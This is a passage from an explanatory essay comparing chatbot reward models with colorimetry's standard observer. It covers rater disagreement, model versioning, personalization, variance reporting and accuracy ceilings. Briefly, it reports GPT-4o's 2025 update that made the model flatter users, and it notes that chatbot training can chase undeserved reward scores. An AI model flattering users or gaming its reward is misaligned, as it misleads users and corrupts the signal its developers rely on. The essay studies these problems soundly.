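Drift accounts for 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The new instructions account for 8 points and the choice of pool for 6. A reward model trained on the first row scores the short answer 0.85 higher, but a lead of 0.20 would fit users' current votes. If users might react to the instructions differently from the original raters, the developer should also test users with the original instructions.

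The developer can make this comparison only if it has kept the old pairs, the exact instructions and a way to contact the raters. The raters still available may not be typical of the original pool.

Changing several things at once makes a problem harder to trace. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too eager to flatter and agree with users. The company later said the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Votes from actual users may help correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters, but the new signal also changed what people were judging, because a thumbs-up on a single answer is a different question from a careful comparison of two answers.

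### When to collect new votes

A reward model's age alone is not a good reason to replace it. The 1931 observer's errors came to matter more because displays changed, and a reward model's errors can matter more when it scores new kinds of responses. The CIE's functions worked best with primaries like those in the original experiments, and a reward model is probably most accurate for responses like the ones its raters compared. Training a chatbot changes its responses, so each check of the reward model should include some from the chatbot's latest version.

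The number of votes needed depends on how small an error must be detected. Near an even split, 400 independent votes give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, enough to detect an error of about 5 points. Detecting an error of 2 points takes about 2,500 votes.

Reweighting existing votes is sometimes enough to correct the average. Suppose programmers cast 90% of the votes and prefer response A 80% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 40% of the time. A's overall share is 76%. If only 30% of users are programmers, the share should be 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40, or 52%. The CIE similarly weighted the British and Soviet data, though it did so to favor the better measurements. Reweighting requires a record of who cast each vote, and it gives noisy results if the underrepresented group cast only a few.

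If the pool contains nobody from the missing group, or the instructions were wrong, the developer needs new votes. It makes sense to collect most of them where the predictions failed, just as Judd changed ȳ only below 460 nm. A neural network is harder to correct locally than a table, because the same parameters produce all its scores. Training on new votes about refusals might change the scores for computer code, so the developer should also recheck the types of prompts that had no problem before.

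### What a new version makes incomparable

No formula can convert an old reward model's scores into a new one's, because two responses with the same old score may have different new ones. A 1931 Z value can't be converted into Judd's for the same reason. A rule such as "discard every response that scores below 2" may keep a very different set of responses under the new model, even if both models rank the responses in the same order.

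Training settings chosen for the old reward model also have a different effect with the new one. If the new model's scores are twice as far apart, the same penalty strength λ lets the chatbot move much further from its original behavior. In the earlier example, a small score gap more than tripled the odds of the favored response. Doubling that gap would multiply the odds by 11 instead.

A developer who has stored the prompts and responses can score them again with the new reward model, just as a company that has stored spectra can recalculate its colors. Running the old and new models on the same responses for a while shows where they disagree. Each version should have its own name and checksum, and a record of the rater pool, the instructions, the dates and the rule for combining votes.

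NVIDIA already gives its preference datasets separate names. When reward models trained on different releases give different scores, a change of raters is one possible cause, and the names at least let users identify which pool of raters each model's training data came from.

Developers could also follow the CIE by keeping the old version for comparisons with past results and using a corrected one for new work. People might still keep using the old version for everything, but this is less likely with a private reward model, since one company can switch all its systems at once. A public benchmark that uses a reward model as its judge is more like the 1931 observer, because every published score is a reason to keep the judge unchanged. Its maintainers could make switching easier by storing every response they score and announcing in advance when they will retire each version.

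## Choosing one standard, several, or one for each person

A manufacturer can specify colors for one standard observer, for several typical observers or for each customer. A developer can likewise train a chatbot with one reward model, one for each group of users or one for each user. More standards can suit people better, but they require more data and make results harder to compare.

Color scientists have begun to choose among these options by product. The CIE's *Personal Colour Management for Display Devices and Consumer Products* (2025), a workshop description, proposes designing some products to reduce mismatches across observers and tailoring others, such as phones, to their owners.

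### How much there is to gain

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the possible gain as a game. A developer chooses response A or B for a randomly selected user and wins if the user prefers it. With one standard, the developer has to choose before knowing who the user is. With personal standards, the developer can choose afterwards. If p is a user's chance of preferring A, the best possible win rates are:

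one standard: the larger of average p and 1 − average p
one per person: the average of whichever is larger, p or 1 − p

The firm, unsure and mixed pools from the section on inconsistency show how much this can matter. All three split 60/40 in favor of A. Raters in the firm pool never change their answers, those in the unsure pool all lean slightly toward A, and the mixed pool has two groups that lean strongly in opposite directions.

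| Pool | One standard | One per person | One per person, learned from a single vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Unsure | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| Mixed | 60% | 88% | 79% |

The last column shows the win rate if the developer sees one vote from each user on this pair and follows it from then on. In the unsure pool, 60% of users then get A and 40% get B, so the win rate is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. Personalizing to votes that people might not repeat is therefore worse than giving everyone A.

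Two standards would do as well as one per person in the firm and mixed pools, because each contains only two kinds of rater.

### The case for one standard

A single standard lets a buyer and a seller check a contract. In Bai (2026), *Improving Perceptual Color Matching Performance between Different Backlight Displays*, a monitor had to reproduce a print to within an average of 4.0 ΔE00 over all test colors and 3.0 over grays, with no difference above 6.5. An LED monitor met the first limit but failed the other two, with an average of 3.22 for grays and a largest difference of 6.81. After a correction based on people's matches, these fell to 1.38 and 6.46, so the monitor passed. If the buyer and the seller each used color-matching functions for their own eyes, the same monitor could correctly pass for one and fail for the other.

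A shared standard is also easier to criticize. Everyone used the same published tables of the CIE's functions, so Judd and Thornton could show that the functions were wrong. If every user had a private reward model, a researcher who found that one model rewarded flattery would not know whether the others did.

A single standard can be updated. A CIE committee, described in the CIE's *Optimized Colour Matching Functions for Display Colour Consistency*, aims to standardize a new set of colour matching functions for displays, to reduce the mismatches caused by errors in the 1931 observer. In Ko and colleagues' small experiment with a laser projector, all the observers shared most of the error, so correcting the average would have removed most of the mismatch without measuring any individual.

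Engineers can also change a display's lights instead of the standard observer. *Spectral Definition of Standard Color Space Primaries for Display* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each display primary a simple standard spectrum and reports that this significantly reduces variation between observers. A developer could similarly keep one reward model and have the chatbot choose responses that more people accept.

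A more accurate average does not help when no response suits everyone. Barreto and colleagues imagine that 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Giving everyone the more popular answer leaves the same 49% dissatisfied every time. Choosing between the answers at random leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

### Several typical observers

Film studios have a practical reason to want more than one standard observer, because several people may have to judge the same scene on different displays. *Using Categorical Observers to Minimize Metameric Failures on Wide Color Gamut Displays* (Meininger, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) cites the hypothesis that more suitable functions than the 1931 observer's would reduce mismatches between displays and make film production more efficient.

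Sarkar and colleagues proposed in 2010 to sort people into a few categories, each with its own color-matching functions. In *Categorical observers for metamerism* (2020), Asano and Fairchild combined this idea with the individual observer model and a method for clustering similar functions. They found that ten categories were enough for personalized imaging, but that predicting individuals' matches on a laser projector could take as many as 50.

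The number of categories needed depends on how many ways people differ. If they differ in only one normally distributed quantity, dividing them at the mean and giving each half its own average removes 64% of the variance, and ten well-chosen groups remove 98%. If they differ in three independent quantities of equal importance, splitting each in two removes the same 64% but requires eight groups. With eight such quantities, it requires 256. The individual observer model varies eight quantities, so ten categories are probably enough only because some of the quantities matter much more than others on most displays.

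People can find their category without a laboratory measurement. In *Physiologically personalized color management for motion picture workflows* (2020), observers chose the best match among versions of natural images, and the experimenters could reliably assign them to a category from these choices.

Recent tests suggest that color matching functions for clusters of people can work nearly as well as individual ones. In *Investigating Soft-proofing Performance using Individual Color Matching Functions*, Hong and Bai (2025) asked 45 people to adjust seven colors on a screen until they matched a print. Functions derived from each person's own settings performed better than the 1931 observer for every color except magenta and yellow, and several of the functions for clusters also did well.

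In a follow-up described in Bai's slides, five people picked the best of six versions of each color. One version used the 1931 observer, one the group's average, one the person's own functions, and the other three used one cluster each.

| Version | Times chosen, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Person's own functions | 16 |
| Cluster 1 | 11 |
| 1931 observer | 7 |
| Cluster 2 | 1 |
| Cluster 3 | 0 |
| Group's average | 0 |

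All five people chose cluster 1 for at least one color, and hardly anyone chose another. This looks more like one correction that suited everybody fairly well than like people belonging to different categories.

Bai's method also can't represent observer metamerism. It produces each person's functions by applying a 3 × 3 matrix to the 1931 functions, so two lights with equal tristimulus values for the standard observer also have equal values under each person's functions. These functions are in effect color corrections for one monitor and one print. That may be all a photographer needs, but the corrections might not work on another display.

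### Groups of raters

A reward model for a group of raters is the counterpart of a categorical observer. Barreto and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues that finds the groups from the votes. An algorithm of this type starts with rough guesses about what each group prefers. It then estimates which group each rater belongs to, refits each group's reward model to the votes of its likely members, and repeats these two steps.

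For example, suppose one group picks the shorter of two answers 80% of the time and an equally large group picks it 30% of the time. A rater who picks the shorter answer in four of five pairs has a 94% chance of belonging to the first group. The estimate requires rater IDs, since five anonymous votes could have come from five people.

A developer with several reward models must still decide what the chatbot should do. Chakraborty and colleagues train one chatbot to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, so all users get the same compromise. Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate chatbot with each reward function. The developer can then show users several answers, merge the answers into one, let users choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot at random for each request. Random selection makes sense for stories, where variety is useful, but not for medical advice.

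A developer could instead define groups by age, nationality or politics. This is simpler than sorting people by their color matches or votes, but less direct and less accurate. Halpern and colleagues note that such traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. The same is true of color vision, even though age physically changes the eye. In Stockman's measurements of 100 people aged 8 to 79, age explained at most 33% of the variance in any quantity in the model, and 1% for the yellow pigment.

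Splitting raters into small groups also leaves little data for each group. NVIDIA's latest preference dataset has about 121,000 retained judgments. Ten equal groups would have about 12,000 each, but dividing raters by four traits with five levels each would create 625 groups with an average of fewer than 200 judgments.

### Different standards for different situations

Some apparent differences between people are differences in what they need at the moment. A physics student may want a technical explanation of why the sky is blue for an essay and a simple one for a younger sister. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying the context and then predicting the preference given that context.

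Researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 pairs of examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. A reward model was right 51% of the time without the context, about the same as guessing, and 87% of the time with it. A model they trained for the task reached 98.5%. The examples were deliberately clear, so real requests would be harder. Still, a developer who attributed these reversals to different kinds of people would be adapting the model to each person when it needed the context.

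Colorimetry's 1931 and 1964 standard observers are for different field sizes, not different groups of people. A developer could similarly use one reward model for code and another for fiction, or give a single model a description of the task. Either way, every user who makes the same request in the same context gets the same standard.

### One standard for each person

Measuring an individual's color vision used to take far too long for ordinary customers. Stockman describes a faster method in which a person matches the same white 11 times, each time with a different set of three colored LEDs. All the mixtures look the same to that person, so they must all produce the same cone responses. A computer adjusts seven quantities in a model of the eye, such as the density of the lens, until the calculated cone responses for the mixtures agree as closely as possible. The 11 matches provide 33 settings,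 three per match, from which to estimate the seven quantities.

A model of one person's color vision can work better with fewer adjustable quantities. In *Validation Experiment for Individual Observer Color Matching Functions*, Li and Smet (2025) had nine people rate matches calculated from a full individual model, a reduced one and the CIE's 2015 functions for 10° fields. The reduced model was the most accurate for seven of the nine. Its designers had removed quantities to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits random errors in a person's settings as if they were features of that person's eyes.

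Overfitting is more serious when the data are collected casually. Samarakoon, Amaratunga and Stanley-Marbell (2020), in *Inferring Human Observer Spectral Sensitivities from Video Game Data*, tried to estimate one person's sensitivity functions from 344 mistakes in a phone game about matching colors. They assumed that each wrong color the player chose looked the same to the player as the right one, although some mistakes may have been careless taps. Without a penalty for departing from the standard observer, the calculation produced physically impossible functions. A suitable penalty made them smooth and plausible, but nobody had measured the player's vision to check them.

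Barreto and colleagues' personalized reward model also relies on data from other people. A neural network first learns a set of numerical features of responses from many raters' votes. The score for a particular user is a weighted sum of these features:

user's score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The features are the same for everyone, and only the weights differ. Suppose response A is 2 units higher than B on the first feature and 1 unit lower on the second. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 scores A higher by 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry model gives that user an 82% chance of choosing A. A user with weights of 0.2 and 2 scores A lower by 1.6, so the chance is 17%. For a new user, the system needs to learn only the weights, which takes far fewer votes than training a whole network.

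The main experiments used votes from 120 simulated raters. GPT-4 had scored each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions, and each rater weighted these four scores differently. The model then learned the preferences of three new simulated users, using 10 to 90 votes from each.

Personalization made little difference for two of the three users when most raters cared about a single quality. The qualities tended to occur together, so even raters who each valued a different one all agreed on 54% of pairs. When Barreto and colleagues created raters with opposite preferences, an ordinary reward model did no better than chance, but the personalized one predicted the new users' votes about as well as before. With ten votes, it did better than two leading chatbots of the time for two of the users and about as well for the third.

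Another test used simpler qualities, such as length and the number of adjectives. The personalized model learned from 30 votes per user and then chose among 40 responses to each prompt. For one user, its choice was better than the ordinary model's 66% of the time, excluding ties.

Like the raters in the firm pool, these simulated raters always give the same answer to the same question. People are less consistent, so learning their preferences would probably take more votes. In another test, Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as raters. With enough votes, the personalized model did at least as well as the ordinary one for each rater, but only on pairs where at least three of the eight had disagreed with the majority.

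### Using a shared standard as the default

A developer can reduce the risk of personalizing to unstable answers by starting from the pool's vote share and moving toward the user's own votes as they accumulate. For n repeated votes on similar pairs, a simple estimate is:

estimated share = (n × user's share + k × pool's share)/(n + k)

Here, k is the within-rater variance divided by the between-rater variance. In the mixed pool, k is 0.78, so a single vote for B lowers the estimated chance that the user prefers A from 60% to 26%. If lasting differences between raters made up only 10% of the variance, k would be 9. One vote for B would then lower the estimate only to 54%, and the developer should still choose A for that user. In the unsure pool, the between-rater variance is zero, so the estimate stays at 60% however the user votes. Calculating k requires repeated votes.

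Personal displays can also work alongside a common standard. The International Color Consortium (ICC) reported in 2025 that no color management workflow accounts for individual color-matching functions. *Transforming Cone Fundamentals to Color Matching Functions* (2025) describes the remaining challenge as using individual functions with images that specify colors for the 1931 observer. In a 2025 talk to the ICC, Derhak proposed converting an individual's values into equivalent standard ones. Files could then keep their standard values while each display adjusted the colors for its owner. Because of observer metamerism, the conversion can't be exact for every object.

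A developer could similarly evaluate every chatbot with a shared reward model and use personal scores only to choose among acceptable responses.

### Questions on which users should not get their own rule

In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, some raters valued helpfulness but preferred less truthful responses. A reward model that learned their tastes perfectly would select falsehoods for them. Barreto and colleagues recommend restricting a personalized model's features or weights to keep it consistent with common ethical norms and scientific consensus.

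Halpern and colleagues prefer a small set of reward functions partly to avoid echo chambers, a related problem in which a chatbot keeps telling users what they already believe. A small set limits how closely a chatbot can follow one user's opinions, but it wouldn't prevent flattery if all the functions rewarded it.

An answer can also affect people other than the user. A user who wants instructions for poisoning a neighbor should not be able to get them by voting for compliant answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a shared idea of good behavior may be reasonable for safety, even if it isn't for other matters.

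If a developer adds a shared safety score to a personal score, a strong enough personal preference can outweigh the safety rule. A response that scores −3 for safety and 4 for personal preference, for example, has a positive total. The developer can prevent this by requiring responses to reach a minimum safety score before the personal model ranks them.

Somebody still has to set that minimum. *Diverging Preferences* found that refusals were a common cause of disagreement, so people don't agree on where it should be. A single safety rule doesn't require raters to be unanimous, because it is justified by its effects on others.

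### Where the comparison with color breaks down

When a phone adjusts its colors for its owner, the goal is the same for everyone. A lemon on the screen should look like the lemon on the table, and the owner can check by comparing them. A preference is a judgment of worth, and there is no object to check it against. A user may prefer an answer that is flattering and wrong. The success of personal color correction is therefore weak evidence that personal reward models would benefit people. But differing from the average is not necessarily an error, and this matters even more for preferences than for color, because there may be no common target that the minority has missed.

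Differences in color vision also come from a few measurable parts of the eye. Stockman traces the shifts in peak wavelength of the long- and medium-wavelength cone pigments mainly to about five amino acids. This is why 11 color matches can describe a person and why Asano and colleagues could simulate a population. Nobody has a comparable list of what makes preferences differ, so a developer has less reason to trust a short test or a simulated population. That makes it more important to test a model on people whose data were not used to build it, as colorimetrists do.

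Using the standard observer doesn't wrong a person whose lens is unusually yellow, although a designer who relies on it may produce a chart that a color-blind person can't read. A rater in the minority, however, is outvoted on how a chatbot should behave, and may be outvoted every time. Industry could reasonably keep a slightly wrong observer because changing it was inconvenient, but inconvenience is a weaker reason to keep a reward model whose errors always fall on the same people. There is a stronger case for copying the CIE's practice of naming the standard used for every number, so that users can find out whose votes a reward model represents.

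Optimization is the most important difference for safety, though it also occurs in color. Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024) explain in *ColorVideoVDP* that engineers often use models of human vision as optimization targets, and they designed their own so that an algorithm can adjust images to improve the score. But additivity limits how badly the standard observer can fail. The error for any light is the sum of the errors at its wavelengths, so someone who knows the errors across the spectrum can calculate the worst case. No such calculation exists for a reward model, and training a chatbot in effect searches an enormous range of text for high scores, including undeserved ones. The 1931 observer's long use is therefore a poor precedent for leaving a reward model unchanged. Laser displays are a more useful precedent because they show the need to test an old standard on whatever new technology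 produces.

### Criteria for choosing

The choice depends first on who has to share the result, and then on how much of the disagreement is lasting.

| Situation | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| Contracts, public benchmarks and comparisons over time | One, with a published version |
| Answers that could harm other people | One minimum rule for all users |
| A cinema screen or a summary for a whole team | One, with colors or responses chosen to limit disagreement |
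| The same person wants different things for different tasks | Several, selected by task |
| Lasting differences that form a few clear groups | Several, assigned by matches or votes |
| A private display, or the length and tone of private answers | One per person, with a shared default |

Repeat votes show whether personalization is worth trying. If people change their answer to the same pair a fraction D of the time, and their second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, no model can predict more than this share of their votes:

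upper limit = (1 + √(1 − 2D))/2

For the mixed pool, D is 0.21 and the limit is 88%. Suppose a single reward model predicts 70% of votes and a model with five groups predicts 85%. Personal models could then add at most 3 percentage points, which may not justify collecting dozens of votes from every user. If the five-group model reached only 72%, personal models could add up to 16 points. The developer should measure all these percentages on votes that the same people cast some weeks later, since a model that has only learned their passing moods will predict those votes less accurately.

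## Reporting the variance that remains

Whichever standard a developer chooses, raters will disagree with it some of the time. Users can allow for this only if the developer reports how often it happens and on what kinds of questions. Nimeroff and colleagues set a precedent in colorimetry with their 1961 tables, which give variances and covariances as well as means. Documents about preference data more often give an average and a measure of agreement, and both can seem more reliable than they are.

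### A ranking that depended on three raters

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited a benchmark they had built. Eight chatbots had expressed the emotion in each of 290 Bangla sentences with one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers each graded every answer from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 grades. Gemma-3-27B had the highest average grade, 3.67, and Grok-4-Fast had the lowest, 3.33.

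A standard test of such a ranking uses the F statistic, which divides the variation between the chatbots' averages by the variation expected from chance alone. F should be close to 1 if the chatbots are equally good, but its value depends on which sources of variation count as chance.

| What counts as chance | Variation between chatbots | Variation due to chance | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater's unevenness from sentence to sentence (the residual) | 11.85 | 0.64 | 18.6 |
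| Raters' disagreement about which chatbots are better | 11.85 | 20.25 | 0.59 |

Chance would almost never produce an F of 18.6, but it would produce an F of at least 0.59 about 76% of the time.

To see why the two tests differ, suppose three raters compare chatbots A and B on 290 sentences. One favors A by an average of 0.5 points, one favors B by 0.4 and one favors A by 0.2, so A leads by 0.1. If individual grades scatter by about 0.8 points, the lead has a standard error of 0.04, so it is real for these three people. But as an estimate of what other raters would think, it has a standard error of 0.26, because the three opinions differ so much. More sentences would make the estimates of these three opinions more precise but provide no information about a fourth person's.

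Most researchers test for differences using the residual, which is appropriate only if they care only about these particular raters. By that test, 19 of the 28 pairs of chatbots differed significantly, but none did when Sadab and Sakhawat treated each rater as a single observation. Leaving out one rater moved Claude-3-Haiku from third place to first, and leaving out another moved it to last.

The raters also differed in how much they liked long answers and emojis. For each extra emoji, one rater gave about 0.33 points more, one gave 0.09 more and one gave no more. Each chatbot's average number of emojis explained 79% of the variance between the chatbots' scores. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only answers with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first.

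The calculation that 27 raters would be enough for a reliable ranking is probably optimistic. The usual estimate of the true variance between chatbots subtracts 20.25 from 11.85, which gives a negative number, so the best estimate is zero. If the chatbots are equally good on average, no number of raters will produce a reliable ranking, but three raters are too few to establish that they are.

### Correlation is not agreement

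Sadab and Sakhawat originally reported correlations of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17 between pairs of raters as evidence of low but positive agreement. But correlation doesn't measure differences in how generous raters are. If one rater grades three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another grades them 3, 4 and 5, their correlation is a perfect 1 even though they never give the same response the same grade.

Krippendorff's alpha takes such differences into account:

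alpha = 1 − (average disagreement on the same item) / (average disagreement between any two grades)

In the example, the raters differ by 2 points on every response, so the average squared difference is 4. The average squared difference between two grades picked at random from all six is also 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0, which means that two grades of the same response are, on average, no closer than two grades of different responses.

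In the emoji study, the three raters' average grades were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Alpha was 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.039, so the raters barely agreed.

A low alpha undermines claims about absolute quality, because an average of 3.5 out of 5 means little if another panel might have given 2.9 or 4.3. It doesn't by itself invalidate a ranking, since a generous rater raises every chatbot's score. A document should therefore give alpha and each rater's average alongside the grades, and separately report how much raters disagree about the ranking.

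Raw percentages of agreement can mislead when one label is very common. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful, but chance alone would have produced 74.7%. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

kappa = (0.843 − 0.747)/(1 − 0.747) = 0.38

The judges agreed 94.2% of the time on whether answers were correct. Agreement was only ten percentage points higher, but kappa doubled to 0.77.

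Agreement also depends on whether the developer measures it before or after raters discuss their differences. Raters in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) agreed 63% of the time when they ranked reports independently and about 85% after discussion. Discussion can correct misreadings, but people may also give way to a confident colleague. The 63% figure is a better guide to how often new raters would agree.

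Reports should include intervals for small checks too. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) rechecked 5% of its 1,331 pairs (about 67) and found agreement of around 80%. With a sample that small, the 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 90%.

### What a reward model's documentation should state

| Item | Why users need it |
|---|---|
| The rater pool, and which people, votes and pairs the developer removed | Removals can change the average and make agreement look higher |
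| Votes per item and repeats per rater | Few votes give imprecise vote shares, and only repeats reveal inconsistency |
| Within-rater and between-rater variance, with intervals | Lasting differences are a reason to consider more than one standard |
| The distribution of vote shares for each type of prompt | An overall average can hide a type on which raters are evenly divided |
| Whether disagreements move together across items | The same people may be outvoted every time |
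| How well predicted probabilities match vote shares | A large score difference may not mean broad support |
| How many labels and rankings change when raters are resampled | Another panel might reach a different conclusion |
| The version, dates and instructions | Scores from different versions may not be comparable |

A developer should measure the variance components in its own pool instead of using estimates from other datasets. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analyzed four datasets of ratings of offensive or hateful language. The effects of rater characteristics and wording varied considerably across them, even though the tasks were related.

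A standard deviation leaves out some of the information in the distribution of votes or grades. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that raters' disagreements often form clusters or opposite poles instead of small fluctuations around a mean. A simple histogram would show these patterns.

Whether the same people disagree with the majority each time can matter more to users than how common disagreement is. Suppose 30% of users are outvoted on each of ten questions. If a different random 30% is outvoted each time, almost nobody is outvoted on all ten, but if it is always the same 30%, those users never get the answer they prefer. The average vote share is 70% in both cases.

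The rater weights in Barreto and colleagues' personalized model can describe such patterns, as can those in a similar method explained in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026). A developer could report how many shared features are needed to fit the votes and how widely the weights vary across raters.

For preferences, checking a model's calibration means comparing its predictions with vote shares. The model is calibrated if responses that it predicts will get 70% of the vote do get 70% on average. Calibration has another meaning when questions have correct answers. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), votes are calibrated if options with 60% of the vote are correct 60% of the time.

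A model can pass this test and still be wrong about every pair. If half of the pairs split 90/10 and the other half 50/50, predicting 70% for all of them gives the right average. Detecting this error requires many votes on the same pair. For a pair that truly splits 70/30, the observed share has a standard error of 26 percentage points with three votes and 9 with twenty-five.

To resample raters, an analyst draws people at random from the panel until the new panel is as large as the original. Some people may appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst keeps all the votes of each person drawn, recalculates the results, and repeats the whole process perhaps 1,000 times. Resampling individual votes would repeat the emoji study's mistake of treating one person's votes as if they came from many people.

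A developer who uses AI judges can relabel the data with different ones. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* did this with three other AI models, and 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner while 1.2% reversed. The other 7.1% presumably no longer had a clear winner.

### What recent documents disclose

The most thorough account of a rater pool is in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces Meta's Community Alignment dataset. About 3,600 people in five countries contributed, and Meta removed more than 350 for repeatedly failing quality checks. The appendix compares the pool with its targets and explains the gaps. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. All raters had to know some English, which may have excluded less educated people in other countries.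 Meta then recruited more people from underrepresented groups and published smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

NVIDIA documents its raters' locations well. Wang and colleagues give the share of raters in each country for each type of prompt. About 57% of the raters of general prompts were in the United States. Of those who judged code, 25% were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. If a reward model behaves differently on code, the difference could therefore come from the raters as well as the task. The paper describes its filtering rules but does not seem to report how many votes and pairs they removed.

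Some recent datasets have enough votes per item to show how people split. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs and graded each of 750 single responses. The paper includes histograms of the disagreement and reports that reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely where raters disagreed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected ten judgments per item from a pool of 550 people and let them give a neutral answer, which they did 7% of the time.

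Planned repeats are much rarer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again. The paper also reports excluding 151 of its 972 original judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, the best-known benchmark for reward models, mostly from prompts for which they could establish that one response was right and three were wrong, and they were cautious about safety questions on which users might disagree. This is a sensible way to test accuracy, but a high score is little evidence of how a model handles disagreement among raters. A partial exception is a set of 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well on these,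 a model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one and keep the differences among correct answers small.

| Source | Pool and removals | Votes per item | Repeats | Spread of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | Detailed | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts | None found | Individual votes available |
| Wang and colleagues | Countries and rules, no count of removals found | 3 to 5, of which 3 kept | None found | After filtering |
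| *Artificial Hivemind* | In an appendix | 25 | None found | Histograms |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Counts of both | 1 | 75 | Ties and strength of preference |
| Malik and colleagues | Mostly no raters | Mostly no votes | None | Mostly avoided |

None of these documents seems to separate within-rater from between-rater variance or to resample its raters. Where the individual votes are public, other researchers could do some of this analysis.

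Some study designs make it impossible to measure rater disagreement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) divided 2,830 items among five people, apparently without overlap. If one person's grades are lower than the others', nobody can tell whether that person was stricter or had worse responses to judge.

Other developers besides NVIDIA have measured agreement after making the votes more uniform. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), a reward model for videos, raters discussed their conflicts after each pilot batch of 200 pairs and began the main work only once agreement had stabilized. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) kept only pairs on which a further AI check confirmed the original label. Two people then agreed well on a sample, with kappas above 0.7, but the check may already have removed the pairs they were most likely to disagree on.

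AI judges also make ratings more uniform. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, while AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. A developer who uses AI judges to estimate how much people disagree would probably underestimate it.

### How accurate a model could be

A reward model's accuracy of 70% might be poor or close to the highest achievable, depending on how much raters disagree. If the model applies a single standard to all raters, its expected accuracy can't exceed the majority's average share, which is 60% when every pair splits 60/40.

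With few votes per pair, this ceiling is easy to overestimate. Three votes on a pair that truly splits 60/40 will be unanimous 28% of the time and split two to one the other 72%. The majority's observed share therefore averages:

0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 67% = 76%

The estimate is circular, because the same votes choose the winner and count in its favor. Splitting the raters avoids this. One group of three chooses the winner, and the developer checks the choice against other raters' votes. The group will choose A 65% of the time, so the expected accuracy is:

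0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 40% = 53%

This estimate is too low, because three people sometimes choose the less popular response. On average, the true ceiling lies between the two estimates, which converge as the number of votes increases. A developer can report both estimates.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated what share of a model's errors no model could have avoided. The data were emotion labels for online comments, with an average of 3.4 raters per comment. Splitting the raters gave estimates from 38% to 103%, depending on how the calculation corrected for small samples and careless labels. A figure above 100% is impossible, since it would mean the model had beaten the best possible one. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

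There is a different ceiling for predicting the average grade. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, asked people to grade how safe they would feel on the streets in 494 photographs. They repeatedly divided each photograph's raters into random halves and found that the two halves' averages had a correlation of 0.356. A standard correction then estimates the reliability of the full group:

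reliability = 2 × 0.356/(1 + 0.356) = 0.525

Even a perfect model could not correlate with these averages above about 0.72, the square root of the reliability. (Parkinson and colleagues give 0.737, slightly more than their figures imply.) Their model reached 0.262, so disagreement among raters explains only part of its weakness. They estimate that the ceiling would be 0.37 with one rating per photograph and 0.87 with twenty, because averages of more ratings are more precise. The 60% ceiling on predicting single votes would stay the same however many people voted, so a document should state which kind of ceiling it is reporting.

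Repeat votes give a third estimate of the ceiling, for a model that knows each user's tastes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called a response "much better" preferred the same one again 74% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, no model could predict more than about 85% of such votes. The ceiling also can't be below 74%, because predicting a person's more likely choice is right at least as often as two of that person's votes agree.

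The paper's reward model was 72.8% accurate on these clear preferences, so it might be close to the best possible accuracy or 12 percentage points below it. Even that range is too narrow, because it is based on 46 repeats from ten people, and an interval for the 74% alone runs from about 61% to 87%. Participants could also answer "about the same", which the formula does not account for.

The ceiling that rater disagreement sets on a reward model's accuracy is most misleading when people take it for a limit on AI. It applies to one pool of raters, one set of questions and one kind of information. Removing contested pairs raises it, and a model personalized to individual raters can exceed the ceiling for a shared standard. If raters share a mistake, a model can reach the ceiling by repeating that mistake.

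### Costs and objections

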